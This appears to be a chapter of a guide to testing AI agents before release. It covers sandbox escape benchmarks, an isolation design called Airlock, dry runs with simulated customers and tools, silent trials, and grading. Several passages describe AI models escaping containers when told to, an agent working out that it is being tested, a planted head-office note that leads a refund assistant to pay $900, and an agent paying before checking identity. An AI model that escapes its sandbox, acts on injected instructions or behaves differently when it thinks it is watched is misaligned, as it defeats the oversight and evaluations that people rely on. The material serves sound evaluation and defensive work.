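Stronger isolation can make an AI tool harder to monitor. Companies that tried Claude Cowork found that their security software could not monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this does not replace live monitoring.

### SandboxEscapeBench

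In March 2026, AISI and a researcher at the University of Oxford published SandboxEscapeBench, a test of how well containers hold capable agents. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes a sandbox within a sandbox. The agent gets a command line in a container that runs inside a virtual machine. A file with a secret text is stored in the virtual machine, outside the container. The agent is told to get out, and it succeeds if it submits the secret text. An agent that escapes the container is still inside the virtual machine, where it can do no harm.

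Each of the 18 tasks contains one planted weakness of a publicly documented kind. Four are in the software that manages groups of containers, eight in the software that starts and confines a single container (including careless settings), and six in the kernel. Security experts rated the tasks' difficulty from 1 to 5. AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* estimates that a professional would need less than half an hour for a task at level 1 or 2 and one to two hours for the hardest. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text read or written) per attempt.

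GPT-5 escaped in 50% of its attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 in 49%, compared with 18% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and 16% for GPT-OSS-120B, which anyone can download. The top two models each succeeded in 40% of attempts at level 3 and in none at levels 4 and 5. Many attempts cost about a dollar, so someone with a small budget could make hundreds.

GPT-5.2, a newer model than GPT-5, reached only 27%. Marchand and colleagues suspect that a change in training weakened its skills as an agent, but their analysis of the transcripts suggests that part of the drop may reflect unwillingness. GPT-5.2 gave up before using its full budget in 92% of its failed attempts, and about 46% of all its attempts contained language resembling a refusal. If so, the score reflects the model's tendencies as well as its abilities.

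The results were out of date within two months, when the team tested newer models. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, solved every task at least once in five attempts. These later runs allowed 100 million tokens per attempt, forty times the original limit, so the higher scores reflect both a better model and many more tokens. In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed attempts, the sandbox had stopped responding after the model's attack. The public tasks are now too easy to measure successors such as Mythos 5.2, although AISI keeps a private set.

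### What planted weaknesses cannot show

A high score means that a model can find and exploit a known weakness when one is present and the model has been told to escape. The score doesn't measure how likely a model is to escape from a fully patched, carefully configured container, or whether an agent given an ordinary task would try to escape. The benchmark also leaves out unknown flaws and attacks on the hypervisor, and nobody monitors the agent while it works.

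Low scores don't prove that a sandbox is safe either. Models' success rose steadily with their token budget, and Marchand and colleagues warn against ruling out a weakness because no model found it on a small budget.

While specialists were developing a test of sandbox escapes, models found four ways out that the designers had not planned, including default login details that were still active in the virtual machine. The designers noticed these only when they read the transcripts. A retailer's IT department would probably miss more. This supports the advice of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which Marchand and colleagues endorse, to treat a virtual machine as the minimum and put a container with few privileges inside it, so that a single oversight is not enough to let a model escape.

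### Airlock: a supervisor in a separate virtual machine

In July and August 2026, agents under test acted on real outside systems. After these incidents, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) at Imperial College London and Microsoft started in *Airlock* from the more pessimistic assumption that the agent has already taken over its entire virtual machine, including the kernel, and that the host computer may be helping it. They ask what could still enforce the rules and keep trustworthy logs.

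One design relies on a processor feature that shields a virtual machine's memory even from the computer it runs on. The agent and a supervisor each get their own shielded machine. The agent's machine has no network card or disk of its own, so every file request and connection has to go through the supervisor. When the agent wants to contact a service, the supervisor checks the address against the policy, replaces the agent's fake credential with the real one and opens the connection itself. It also sends a record to an outside ledger that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. A new encrypted web connection has to wait until the ledger has stored its record. If an attacker later also takes control of the supervisor, the earlier entries survive.

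The protection slows some operations far more than others:

| Operation | Cost of Airlock |
|---|---|
| Most file operations | Up to 14% slower |
| Writes that must reach the disk at once | 35% lower throughput, 2.5 times the delay |
| Bulk transfers between agent and supervisor | 51–70% lower throughput |
| Complete agent tasks | 7% longer (91.4 seconds instead of 85.7) |
| Complete tasks with the outside ledger | A further 4% (95.0 seconds) |

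Complete tasks slow down only a little because the agent spends most of its time waiting for the model. The 7% figure is rough, since it comes from 12 tasks with six runs each. Tasks that mainly used the disk finished 4% faster with Airlock, which can only be chance variation in how the agent worked. No processor with the necessary Arm features was on sale, so the team imitated them on a cheap development board.

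The published tests measure Airlock's speed, but no agent has tried to break out of it in them, so the case for its security rests on argument. The tests also don't compare Airlock with rival designs. According to Rashidi, researchers test isolation designs against attackers but almost never against one another on a shared benchmark. Abdollahi and colleagues also exclude the misuse of permitted services, so if the refund assistant pays a stranger $64 through the approved payment service, Airlock will check the connection, allow it and record it.

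### What isolation takes out of the test

Any condition that testers remove for safety is one in which the tool might have failed, so the tool may pass only because that condition is missing. Without internet access, an assistant can't open a link in a customer's email that leads to a page with malicious instructions. If the customers are invented, it may never encounter a family that shares one email address or an order that a clerk corrected by hand three years ago. If the test payment service always responds immediately, testers won't see how the assistant handles a delay.

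Isolation can also cause failures that would not happen in real use, and a tester who sees only the score may blame the agent for them. Under METR's strict setting, some web browsers will not start because they cannot build their own internal sandbox. In another METR set-up, every program has to wait until the system has logged its start. With that wait, a script that launched programs one after another started about 35 a second, compared with about 410 without it.

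An agent may also notice that it is in a test environment. AISI placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in one of its sandboxes and asked it to find out where it was. AISI's *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?* reports that the agent identified the institute, inferred an employee's full name, reconstructed a timeline of research projects and worked out that it was in a test, despite dummy keys and a relay meant to hide these details. Because AISI told OpenClaw to look for clues, the experiment shows what an agent can learn but not how often one would look. Removing every clue would not solve the problem, because an unusually empty environment is also a clue.

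Testers can safely recreate many of the missing conditions. They can save copies of web pages, including malicious ones, on a server inside the sandbox. They can add errors and duplicates to the invented records and program the payment service to fail. They can also use another model to generate the replies of missing software, though this introduces its own errors. Before including anything real, such as a live connection, they should ask how much harm its worst possible use could do. They can let the tool read a public catalogue of kettles, but they should not let it send email to real addresses, even if that would make the test more realistic.

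No single environment suits every test. The retailer can run attack tests in a tightly closed environment and use a second one, with richer data and fewer dangerous tools, to see how the assistant handles the messiness of ordinary use.

### A sandbox for the refund assistant

The following specification is for the closed environment. It assumes that the retailer rents its model and runs the tests on its own equipment.

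| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Tools | The same five as in the live product, with the same names and descriptions; no command line |
| Machine | One virtual machine, with separate containers for the mail server, order database and payment service |
| Controller | Runs outside the virtual machine, holds the key to the rented model and passes on tool calls |
| Network | The sandbox reaches no outside address; the controller reaches only the model's provider |
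| Payment service | Accepts the same commands and returns the same errors as the real one; testers can switch off the $100 limit, delay a reply or lose it |
| Customers | 2,000 invented people with orders, including shared addresses, partial refunds, misspelled emails and missing delivery dates |
| Decoy credentials | A fake administrator password in a staff note and a fake payment key in an old order comment; using either raises an alarm |
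| Reset | Before every run, the controller restores orders, payments and mail from one snapshot |
| Logs | The controller and all three services send entries to a separate machine that accepts additions only |

The controller needs the most care in this design because it is connected to the outside. The developer must make sure that each tool calls the fake services. The safest way to do this is to give the controller no credentials for the real services, so that a mistake in the code produces an error message instead of a real action such as a payment.

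The decoys let the retailer observe misconduct that would otherwise leave no trace. An assistant that finds the fake payment key and tries it in a refund request has overstepped, even if the final order record looks correct. Every decoy has to be unique, and the retailer should confirm that no real system accepts it. Each invented customer can also have a made-up phone number that appears nowhere else, so that a search of the outgoing mail will show whether the assistant has sent one customer's details to another. Anthropic used the same idea after a working malicious prompt ended up in its internal chat, where some of its agents could read it. Staff added a marker string to the thread so that they would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

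The retailer should test the sandbox before it tests the assistant. METR recommends starting with one small run, then checking what the sandbox can reach. Here, an engineer working inside the virtual machine would try to open a public website, contact the real payment company and edit yesterday's log. All three attempts must fail. The engineer would then issue a refund, reset the environment and confirm that the order, the payment record and the confirmation email are gone.

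Testers can then run the cracked kettle case. The order database should show one refund of $64, the payment service one payment, and the mail server one message to the address on the order. In a second run, the payment service makes the payment but its reply is lost, and its log should still show only one payment. In a third, testers switch off the $100 limit and send the fake note from head office about the $900 camera. If the assistant acts on the note, the payment service records a $900 payment, but no real money is sent.

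The mock shop still lacks the payment company's fraud checks, which might block a refund or hold it for a day. If the payment company offers a test version of its service, the retailer could connect the sandbox to it. The retailer would first have to find out everything the assistant could do in that service, and then give the sandbox access to that one outside address.

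## How can a tool be rehearsed on real work without real consequences?

The mock shop shows how the refund assistant handles customers the testers invented. A dry run brings the assistant closer to the retailer's real work. The table lists the main forms of dry run, ordered roughly by how close they are to real use.

| Form | What is real | What testers simulate or hold back | Failures it can reveal | Failures it misses |
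|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of past cases | Old emails and records | All actions, and the customer's response to them | Wrong decisions on familiar requests | Bad follow-up questions; anything new since the records date from |
| Simulated customers and tools | The agent and the policy | Customers and the software the agent uses | Mistakes over a whole conversation | Trouble with the way real customers write or real software responds |
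| Preview mode | The records the agent reads | Every action that would change something | Wrong amounts, orders or recipients | Errors that follow once an action has taken effect |
| Shadow mode | Today's emails and records | All outputs, which nobody uses | Missing data, new kinds of request, delays | The reactions of customers and staff |
| Supervised use | Everything, once a person approves it | Any action the person rejects | Bad proposals, and how staff treat them | Errors the reviewer overlooks; behaviour without a reviewer |

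The order is only rough. A replay uses real emails and a simulation does not, but a simulated customer can answer the assistant's questions.

### Replaying past cases

Before replaying each of last month's emails, the testers have to restore the order database to its state when that email arrived, or the assistant will find refunds that clerks have already paid. If the refund policy has changed since then, they have to restore the old version too.

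Hospitals can replay cases in the same way. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* covers 493 past admissions at one centre. A language model proposed each patient's first antibiotics, and the researchers checked both its choices and the doctors' against prescribing rules fixed in advance. The model followed the rules more closely than the doctors did. The retailer could use this design to avoid treating the clerks' past decisions as correct. But no patient received the model's antibiotics, so the study does not show whether patients would have done better.

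Past records can sometimes help estimate what a different way of deciding would have led to. *AI as an intervention* recommends off-policy evaluation, which estimates this from the results of past decisions. Suppose some of a retailer's clerks gave refunds for kettles that stopped heating after four days and others refused. The retailer could compare how many customers in each group complained or came back to buy again. If every clerk had refused, the retailer would have no refunded customers to compare.

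A replayed conversation is reliable only until the assistant does something the clerk did not do, because the customer's old replies no longer fit after that. OpenAI works within this limit in its own replays by having a new model write only the next reply in a real conversation (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*).

### Simulated customers

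To rehearse a whole conversation, testers need a customer who replies. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses a second language model to play the customer. Its test shop has 500 customers, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and its agent can cancel orders and process returns and exchanges.

For each test, the simulated customer receives a private instruction. In one, Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one, she prefers whichever saves more money. She is also "in debt and sad today, but very brief". The agent has the shop's policy and tools but cannot read the instruction, so it has to find out what she wants. The two models write to each other until the customer ends the conversation. A program then compares the final order database with the only correct result and checks whether the agent's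 messages contained the necessary figures.

This method needs instructions that allow only one correct result. Yao and colleagues ran the agent on each retail task more than 40 times and checked the tasks where it rarely or never succeeded, because an ambiguous instruction can look like an agent failure. An agent can also pass while breaking the shop's policy, for example by returning the bottle without asking for confirmation, because the database still ends up in the correct state.

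Later versions added new conditions. In *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the customer must change settings on a faulty phone while the agent gives advice. Agents succeeded about 20 percentage points less often when they had to guide a customer than when they controlled everything themselves. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) added a bank whose agent must find the relevant rules among about 700 linked documents.

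*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) replaced written messages with simulated phone calls. GPT-5 completed 85% of the tasks in writing, while voice agents completed 31–51% with clear audio and 26–38% with background noise and varied accents. A retailer that plans to put its assistant on the phone therefore cannot rely on tests run by email.

### How simulated customers differ from real ones

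In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in 165 retail and airline tasks from τ-bench. They then ran the same agent on the same tasks with 31 customer simulators. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% of those with simulated customers.

The simulators were too helpful. They tended to supply all the details at once and to stay polite when the agent made a mistake. These are the figures for one of them, GPT-4o:

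| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain polite language | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switch to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

The counts are approximate because software produced them by matching words and patterns. Zhou and colleagues also combined behaviour, task results and customer ratings into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. In a small trial on 50 tasks, a prompt that used the study's findings to tell a simulator to behave more like a person made some habits more human but lowered the index from 70.9 to 64.6.

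The error in a simulated score varies with the task and the customer, so a tester cannot correct it by subtracting 14 points. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on 18 retail tasks, chosen so that its success rate with simulated customers ranged evenly from 0% to 100% and averaged 50%. With human participants in the United States, the agent averaged 45.2%, but the differences were larger at some levels of difficulty. It succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, and 39.0% of the time on those where it had succeeded in 60% of runs. Some of this gap is probably chance, since the simulated success rates came from only five runs per task.

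The agent also worked less well for some groups than for others. It completed 50.6% of tasks successfully for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, though the second group had only 22 participants. A simulator that always writes in the same style would not reveal such a difference. The retailer has reason to check for one, given how its assistant handled misspelled emails about the broken kettle.

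An agent's test score also depends on which model simulates the customer. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%. If a supplier tells the retailer that its agent resolves 80% of test conversations, the retailer should ask which model played the customers.

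Jain and Sandhu also checked whether the simulated customers followed their instructions. In 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the customer had broken at least one. Most often, the customer gave information before the agent asked for it, such as a name and phone number in the opening message. This barely changed the success rate, but the agent made about one fewer tool call per successful conversation. If a simulated customer always gives the order number in the first message, testers can't tell whether a refund assistant would have asked for it. A weakness of this check is that a language model judged the customers' behaviour and one author reviewed only a sample of its judgements.

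Connecting the simulated customer to working software reduces its errors. Barres and colleagues built a mock phone whose settings change only when the customer model issues a command. The customer made errors in 16% of cases with the mock phone, compared with 40% in the older retail tests. A connected customer can still describe things that did not happen. In one of Jain and Sandhu's conversations, the customer claimed to be turning off airplane mode but never issued the command.

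Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. The retailer could ask staff from other departments to play customers who don't mention the order number until the assistant asks. The staff would still be acting, and someone who has lost $64 of their own money may argue for longer.

### Simulated tools

A language model can also stand in for the software that an agent uses. When the agent issues a command, the model writes a reply that the real tool might have sent. The idea goes back to ToolEmu, which Yao and colleagues describe as using language models to emulate tools and expose the risks when agents misuse them. If the retailer wanted the assistant to book couriers, it could test this before anyone built a mock booking system.

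The emulating model's weakness is remembering what has changed. After the assistant orders a refund, the model can easily write "refund accepted" and invent a reference number. But it must also track the changes to the order, the customer's balance and the payment log, or the next look-up will return the wrong answer.

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven models could simulate tools, using 400 tool calls from 167 test environments. For each call, a model received the current records and the tool's program code, and had to predict the tool's reply and the records afterwards. The models got the records right 97–100% of the time when the call changed nothing, but only 10–23% of the time across all calls that changed something. Their accuracy was 36–72% for calls that made one change, and no model exceeded 4% for calls that made five.

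The errors often didn't show in the replies. For four of the models, 50–64% of the wrong predictions involving three or more changes came with exactly the right reply. A tester who read only the replies would think the simulation was working. The scores may exaggerate the problem somewhat, because the models worked without extended reasoning and because a wrong timestamp counted as an error even when no model could have predicted the right one.

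Testers should therefore keep orders and payments in an ordinary database and use a language model only for free text, such as a courier's apology for a late parcel. In τ-bench, ordinary code carries out every change to the database. Such code must still behave like the real tool. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated tools with the real tools of Lark, a workplace app, on 50 recorded interactions, half of them failures. Simulations based only on the documentation produced generic error messages, while those based on the real tools' observed behaviour produced replies roughly three times as similar to the originals. Whether the refund assistant should try again depends on whether the message is "payment failed" or "payment pending".

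*GTM* (2025) describes a single model trained to imitate many tools. The model is meant for training agents quickly and cheaply, so good results at that would not show that it can stand in for a payment system in a test.

### Preview mode

In preview mode, the assistant reads real records through an account that cannot change them. When it tries to pay a refund or send an email, the software saves the action as a draft. A tester can then check the amount, the order and the recipient. Preview mode also tests the assistant on oddities in real records that nobody thought to put in the mock shop.

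The developer has to decide what the software returns after the assistant drafts a refund. If it returns nothing, the run ends, and nobody learns what the confirmation email would have said. If it returns an invented success message, the assistant can continue, but if it checks the order again, it will find no refund and may draft a second one. The best solution is a temporary layer that stores the drafted changes and adds them to whatever the assistant reads later. Building that layer takes work, and mistakes in it will look like mistakes by the assistant.

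Reading can have consequences too. If the assistant opens an email in the shared inbox, the mail program may mark it as read, so a clerk may overlook it. The assistant should therefore work from a copy of the inbox.

Some agents preview their own actions during ordinary work. In *Gecko* (2026), a model tries a series of tool calls in a simulation, receives feedback and revises its plan. The successful plan then guides an agent with the real tools. This can prevent mistakes that the simulation reproduces, but the plan may still fail if a real service, such as a payment company, responds differently.

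### Shadow mode and medicine's silent trials

Shadow mode is best documented in medicine, where researchers usually call it a silent trial. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, also list "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation". But the antibiotics study uses "shadow-mode" for its replay of old admissions, so a buyer who hears that term should ask whether the cases were live.

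A silent trial in Toronto exposed a failure that earlier tests had missed. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (*The silent trial*, 2022) had built a model to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery for a blockage. The model, an image-recognition model rather than a language model, was trained on 1,643 kidney scans. On scans held back from that collection, it scored 0.90 on a scale where 1 means it ranks every blocked kidney above every unblocked one and 0.5 is no better than chance.

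From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran the model on new patients' scans while the doctors treated the children as usual and did not see its predictions. The score fell to 0.50. At the chosen threshold, the model classified all 523 new scans as blocked.

The team suspected that the new patients were the cause, since they were younger and had more blockages on the right side. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the score only to 0.51. The main cause was the image format. The original scans were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the team saved the new images as JPEGs and ran the model again, the score rose to 0.85. They retrained the model on both sets and started a second silent trial, in which it scored 0.91. It still flagged almost half of the unblocked kidneys, which the team accepted because missing a blockage would be worse.

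Replaying more of the original scans would not have revealed the fault, because they were all in the old format. The refund assistant could fail in the same way if the retailer tested it on tidy archived text, while live emails arrive with photographs, signatures and quoted earlier messages. Live records can also be incomplete. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that ran silently in two emergency departments. The paper warns that results on past records may not hold in live use, partly because clinical notes can be missing or unfinished.

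More recently, in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a system of several language model agents designed to find the side effects of certain cancer drugs in doctors' notes. They first ran it on 263 old notes, then silently for three months on 884 new ones. It was less accurate on the new notes. For example, its score for identifying whether the doctor had blamed the drug for a symptom fell from 0.92–0.94 to 0.77, on a scale that penalises both missed cases and false alarms and on which 1 is perfect. Gallifant and colleagues attribute the general decline to changes in how doctors wrote their notes and in the mix of patients.

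A silent trial could not show whether the system would help anyone, so Gallifant and colleagues followed it with a randomised study of 17 research staff. Each reviewed 20 notes, some with the system and some without. The median time per note was 428 seconds without the system and 242 seconds with it. The evidence that staff also became more accurate was weaker.

Hospitals have no agreed way to run these trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) summarises a worldwide review that found no formal guidelines and large differences in methods and measures. Some trials reported figures that had no clinical use, and others did not describe how the model performed in the clinic. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, another review, describes this research as scattered and varied in method. A retailer planning a shadow run will have to set its own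 rules, such as how many weeks to run it and who will judge cases where the assistant and the clerk disagree.

### What shadow mode leaves out

Suppose a customer writes that the kettle she bought for her mother has arrived cracked, but gives no order number. The clerk finds the mother's order by surname and asks that the mother confirm the claim from her own email address. In shadow mode, the assistant drafts a different reply asking for the order number and a photograph, but the customer never receives it.

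Twenty minutes later the customer tells the clerk that her mother doesn't use email and would prefer a phone call. If the retailer passes this message to the assistant, the assistant receives an answer to something only the clerk asked, so its next draft reveals little about how it would have handled its own conversation. If the assistant's draft had been sent, the customer might have sent the photograph at once or given up. She might also have sent someone else's order number, and the assistant might have accepted it.

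The clerk's work also changes the records. If the assistant processes an email an hour after it arrives, the clerk may already have paid the refund, and the payment will be in the records the assistant reads. The retailer therefore has to run the assistant before the clerk acts, or save a copy of the order when the email arrives. Even then, the retailer can use shadow mode to fairly compare only the decisions that the clerk and the assistant could both make from the same information.

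In shadow mode, customers never see the assistant's answers, so they do not adapt to it. In live use, some would learn which phrases lead to a refund and tell others. A month of shadow mode without messages using those phrases does not show that the assistant can resist them. Internal red teams can invent some of these tricks, but they cannot find out how quickly real customers would discover them.

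The retailer also learns nothing about what the clerks would do with the assistant's proposals, because they decide each case themselves. According to *TRIAGE*, a review of how to assess medical AI, silent use can reveal that a model's accuracy has changed, but two important problems appear only when staff see its output. They may start to ignore its warnings because there are too many, or accept its advice without enough thought (automation bias).

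### Supervised use

In supervised use, the assistant proposes each refund and reply, and a clerk approves, edits or rejects it. This is only partly a dry run, because an approved refund moves real money, but the retailer is still testing whether the assistant could work without a clerk's approval. Customers now read and answer the replies, so the retailer can observe whole conversations.

The retailer also learns how its clerks respond to the tool, and they may accept its mistakes. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers an advice tool in 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. Doctors later reviewed 1,469 patient records and found harmful advice in 115 of them. Clinicians were free to reject this advice, but it appeared in their final notes in 67 of those cases. In 118 cases, however, the tool led clinicians to remove a risk that had been in their first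 draft.

A high approval rate is therefore hard to interpret. If clerks approve 98% of proposals, the assistant may be very good, or the clerks may have stopped reading. The retailer can check whether clerks catch errors by adding deliberately wrong proposals to the queue, such as a refund to an address that does not match the order. The payment system must block these even if a clerk approves them. If the clerks catch 30 out of 50, they are missing many obvious errors.

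Supervised use does not show how the assistant would perform alone. A clerk who corrects a wrong amount also prevents the customer's angry reply and whatever the assistant would have done next. The retailer should keep the assistant's original proposals as well as the corrected ones, because the corrected versions show how the assistant and the clerk performed together.

### Why a staged rollout is no longer a dry run

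In a staged rollout, the assistant's actions take effect before anyone reviews them. The assistant handles only a small share of requests, which limits the total damage, but each wrong refund or refusal still costs the retailer or a customer money.

In return, the retailer can see what effects the assistant has. In medicine, according to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a silent stage measures things like missing data, delays and the number of alerts, while a later stage in which people use the output can test whether decisions and patient outcomes improve. For the retailer, the corresponding outcomes include how many customers write again about the same problem, dispute the charge with their bank or stop buying.

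To measure these effects, the retailer should choose at random which customers the assistant serves and compare them with the clerks' customers. If it gives the assistant only the easy requests, the assistant will seem better than the clerks. It should randomize by customer rather than by email, so that nobody moves between the assistant and a clerk mid-conversation.

A small rollout can also miss problems. If the shop receives 1,000 requests a day and the assistant handles one in fifty, or 20 a day, a fault that affects one request in 1,000 will appear about once every 50 days. Fraudsters have little reason to study an assistant they seldom reach, and clerks who still handle 98% of the mail can easily fix its mistakes. Both conditions change as the retailer widens the release, so good results at 2% do not guarantee good results at 50%.

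## How are test runs judged, and how many are enough?

The mock shop and the dry runs give the retailer thousands of trajectories. Somebody has to decide which were acceptable, then work out what the number of failures implies about how the refund assistant will behave with real customers. A weak grader can pass runs that should have failed, and even with a perfect grader, a test with no failures may be too small to rule out an expensive failure rate.

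### What to record and what to judge

For each run, testers need a record of every step the tool took, the state of the orders and payments beforehand, and the versions of the model and its instructions. Without the versions, they won't know later which product they tested. The record should include commands that the software rejected, even though these changed nothing.

Testers judge the final answer, any changes to the systems, any forbidden actions along the way, and near misses. A near miss is a harmful step that had no effect because a limit blocked it or the assistant corrected it in time.

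Suppose the customer with the cracked kettle swaps two digits and writes 5217 instead of 5127:

| Step | What the assistant does | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the email | Kettle from order 5217 has a cracked lid; the customer wants the money back |
| 2 | Looks up order 5217 | A $310 coffee machine that somebody else bought |
| 3 | Orders a refund of $310 on order 5217 | The payment system rejects it as over the $100 limit |
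| 4 | Searches the orders for the sender's surname | Details of six customers, one of whom bought a $64 kettle (order 5127) |
| 5 | Orders a refund of $64 on order 5127 | The payment system accepts |
| 6 | Compares the sender's address with the one on order 5127 | The addresses match |
| 7 | Opens the refund policy | Full refund for damage reported within 30 days |
| 8 | Emails the customer a confirmation | The message leaves |

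The confirmation is correct, and the database shows one refund of $64 on the right order. A test of the final answer and final state would pass this run. So would a test for the required tool calls, since the assistant did check the address and read the policy. But it did both after paying, so if the addresses had differed, a stranger would already have had the money. Step 3 is a near miss and probably the worst fault, because the payment would have gone through if order 5217 had been for a $90 toaster. Step 4 may be acceptable, depending on whether the retailer lets its clerks browse customers by surname.

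*Beyond Task Completion* (2026) examines 32 runs in which GPT-5, working as an airline's agent, got full marks for the result but a model grader flagged problems with its procedure. The grader was right in 30 of them, where the agent had, for example, offered compensation that the policy did not allow or misstated the cancellation rules. In the other two, the grader had flagged the agent for something the simulated environment did.

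Some procedural faults hardly matter, though. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) looks for broken rules in runs with perfect scores on τ²-Bench, the test with simulated customers. In 128 of 140 runs by Claude, the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which was against the rules but harmless. In 11 instances, an agent did arithmetic without the calculator the rules required, which is more worrying because the next answer might be wrong.

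Anthropic warns against the opposite mistake of requiring an exact sequence of steps, since agents often find valid routes that the testers did not foresee. Its Opus 4.5 model once "failed" a flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the policy that gave the customer a better result. The rule that identity must be checked before any payment avoids most of this problem, because it catches the run above but still lets the assistant read the policy first or last.

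### Rules, people and other models

A grader can be a program with fixed rules, a person or another model. Anthropic advises developers to use rules wherever they can, models where the task needs judgement, and people mainly to check the models' grading.

Rule-based checks cost little to run and give the same verdict every time. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* gives the example of a user asking an agent about the weather, where the test passes only if the agent ran a web search, whatever it answered. But a mistake in a rule affects every run. Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, partly because the grader rejected 96.12 when the reference answer was 96.124991…. After Anthropic fixed such errors and gave the model a less restrictive set-up, the score rose to 95%. METR found that some tasks in one of its own tests had instructions to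 reach a certain score, but the grader required a higher one, so models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them.

Human reviewers can deal with faults that no written rule covers, but they are slow and they disagree. In *Is it my preference?* (2026), which concerns attacks on agents' memories, two people labelled the same 200 items and agreed on 88.5% of them. A third person settled the differences, and a model grader matched the final labels on 90% of the items.

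Raw percentages like these overstate how well graders agree when one verdict is much more common than the other. *AgentLTL* (2026) compares a fixed rule with a model grader on 1,917 runs, where both judged whether the evidence in the run supported the agent's answer. They agreed 77.6% of the time, but the rule accepted only 20.9% of the answers and the model only 6.4%. Two graders giving random verdicts at those rates would both accept 1.3% of the answers and both reject 74.0%, so they would agree about 75.4% of the time.

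Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the largest agreement beyond chance that was possible:

κ = (77.6 − 75.4) / (100 − 75.4) = 0.09

A κ of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The 0.09 shows that the graders were in effect answering different questions, but not which one was wrong.

Other recent measurements found much better agreement between model graders and people. *iPrefBench* (2026) tests agents that operate a phone according to the owner's preferences, and its model grader nearly always agreed with people about whether the agent had succeeded. *AppellateGen* (2026), which had four legal experts review 50 appeal cases, reported the weakest result among these comparisons with people.

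| Source | Who the comparison is between | Items | Raw agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *iPrefBench* | Model and person | 100 runs | 97.0% | 0.94 |
| *Is it my preference?* | Model and settled human labels | 200 | 90.0% | 0.80 |
| *Is it my preference?* | Two people | 200 | 88.5% | 0.77 |
| *AppellateGen* | Model and legal experts | 50 cases | not given | 0.45 |
| *AgentLTL* | Model and fixed rule | 1,917 runs | 77.6% | 0.09 |

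A retailer has to measure its own grader rather than pick one from this table, because agreement depends so heavily on the question. "Did the customer get $64?" is closer to the phone tasks, and "Was it fair to refuse?" is closer to the appeal cases. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) describes a sound way to measure a grader. Three experts each labelled the same 100 trajectories, 20 from each of five agent set-ups, without seeing the model's verdicts. They had exactly the same information as the model, so any disagreement came from judgement, not missing facts.

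Model graders also make systematic errors. *BabelJudge* (2026) names three that can occur when a model compares two trajectories. It may choose the longer one even if the extra steps add nothing, overlook a call to a tool that does not exist, or overlook a wrong value in a call. Testers can easily copy the method for detecting these errors, which is to damage a correct run in a known way and check whether the grader still chooses the original. The retailer could change $64 to $640, or move the address check to after the payment.

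*SecRespond* (2026) had GPT, Claude and Gemini models grade agents responding to computer break-ins. It found no noticeable favouritism towards models from the grader's own family, which is a common worry. The graders were also slightly stricter than a human expert. These results are reassuring for this one task, but a different scoring guide could change them.

### A grader that noticed faults and passed them anyway

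The number of real faults a grader catches matters most before a rollout, and its agreement with people is a poor measure of that. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. They compared its automatic quality gate with a thorough human review of test conversations. In one batch, the reviewers found nine recurring faults, and the gate had caught two of them. With only nine faults, the true share caught could be anywhere from 6% to 55%. In a batch of 100 conversations, the reviewers confirmed 23 defects and the gate flagged nothing.

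The model grader behind the gate wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of these notes concerned the confirmation step or the contents of the cart. But its scoring form had only three headings, for the customer's intent, the brand's tone of voice and personalisation, and it filed 113 of the 114 notes under tone of voice. These included notes on test conversations in which a customer remembers a dairy allergy halfway through and asks the agent to confirm the order anyway.

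Better headings alone would not have helped, because the developers had built the gate to fail only on crashes, missing replies and a few fixed checks, so it never read the grader's scores. The paper is therefore weaker evidence against model graders than its title suggests. It more strongly supports the view that organisations should test the whole path from a grader's note to a blocked release. The retailer can do this by feeding in a run it knows is bad and checking that the release is blocked.

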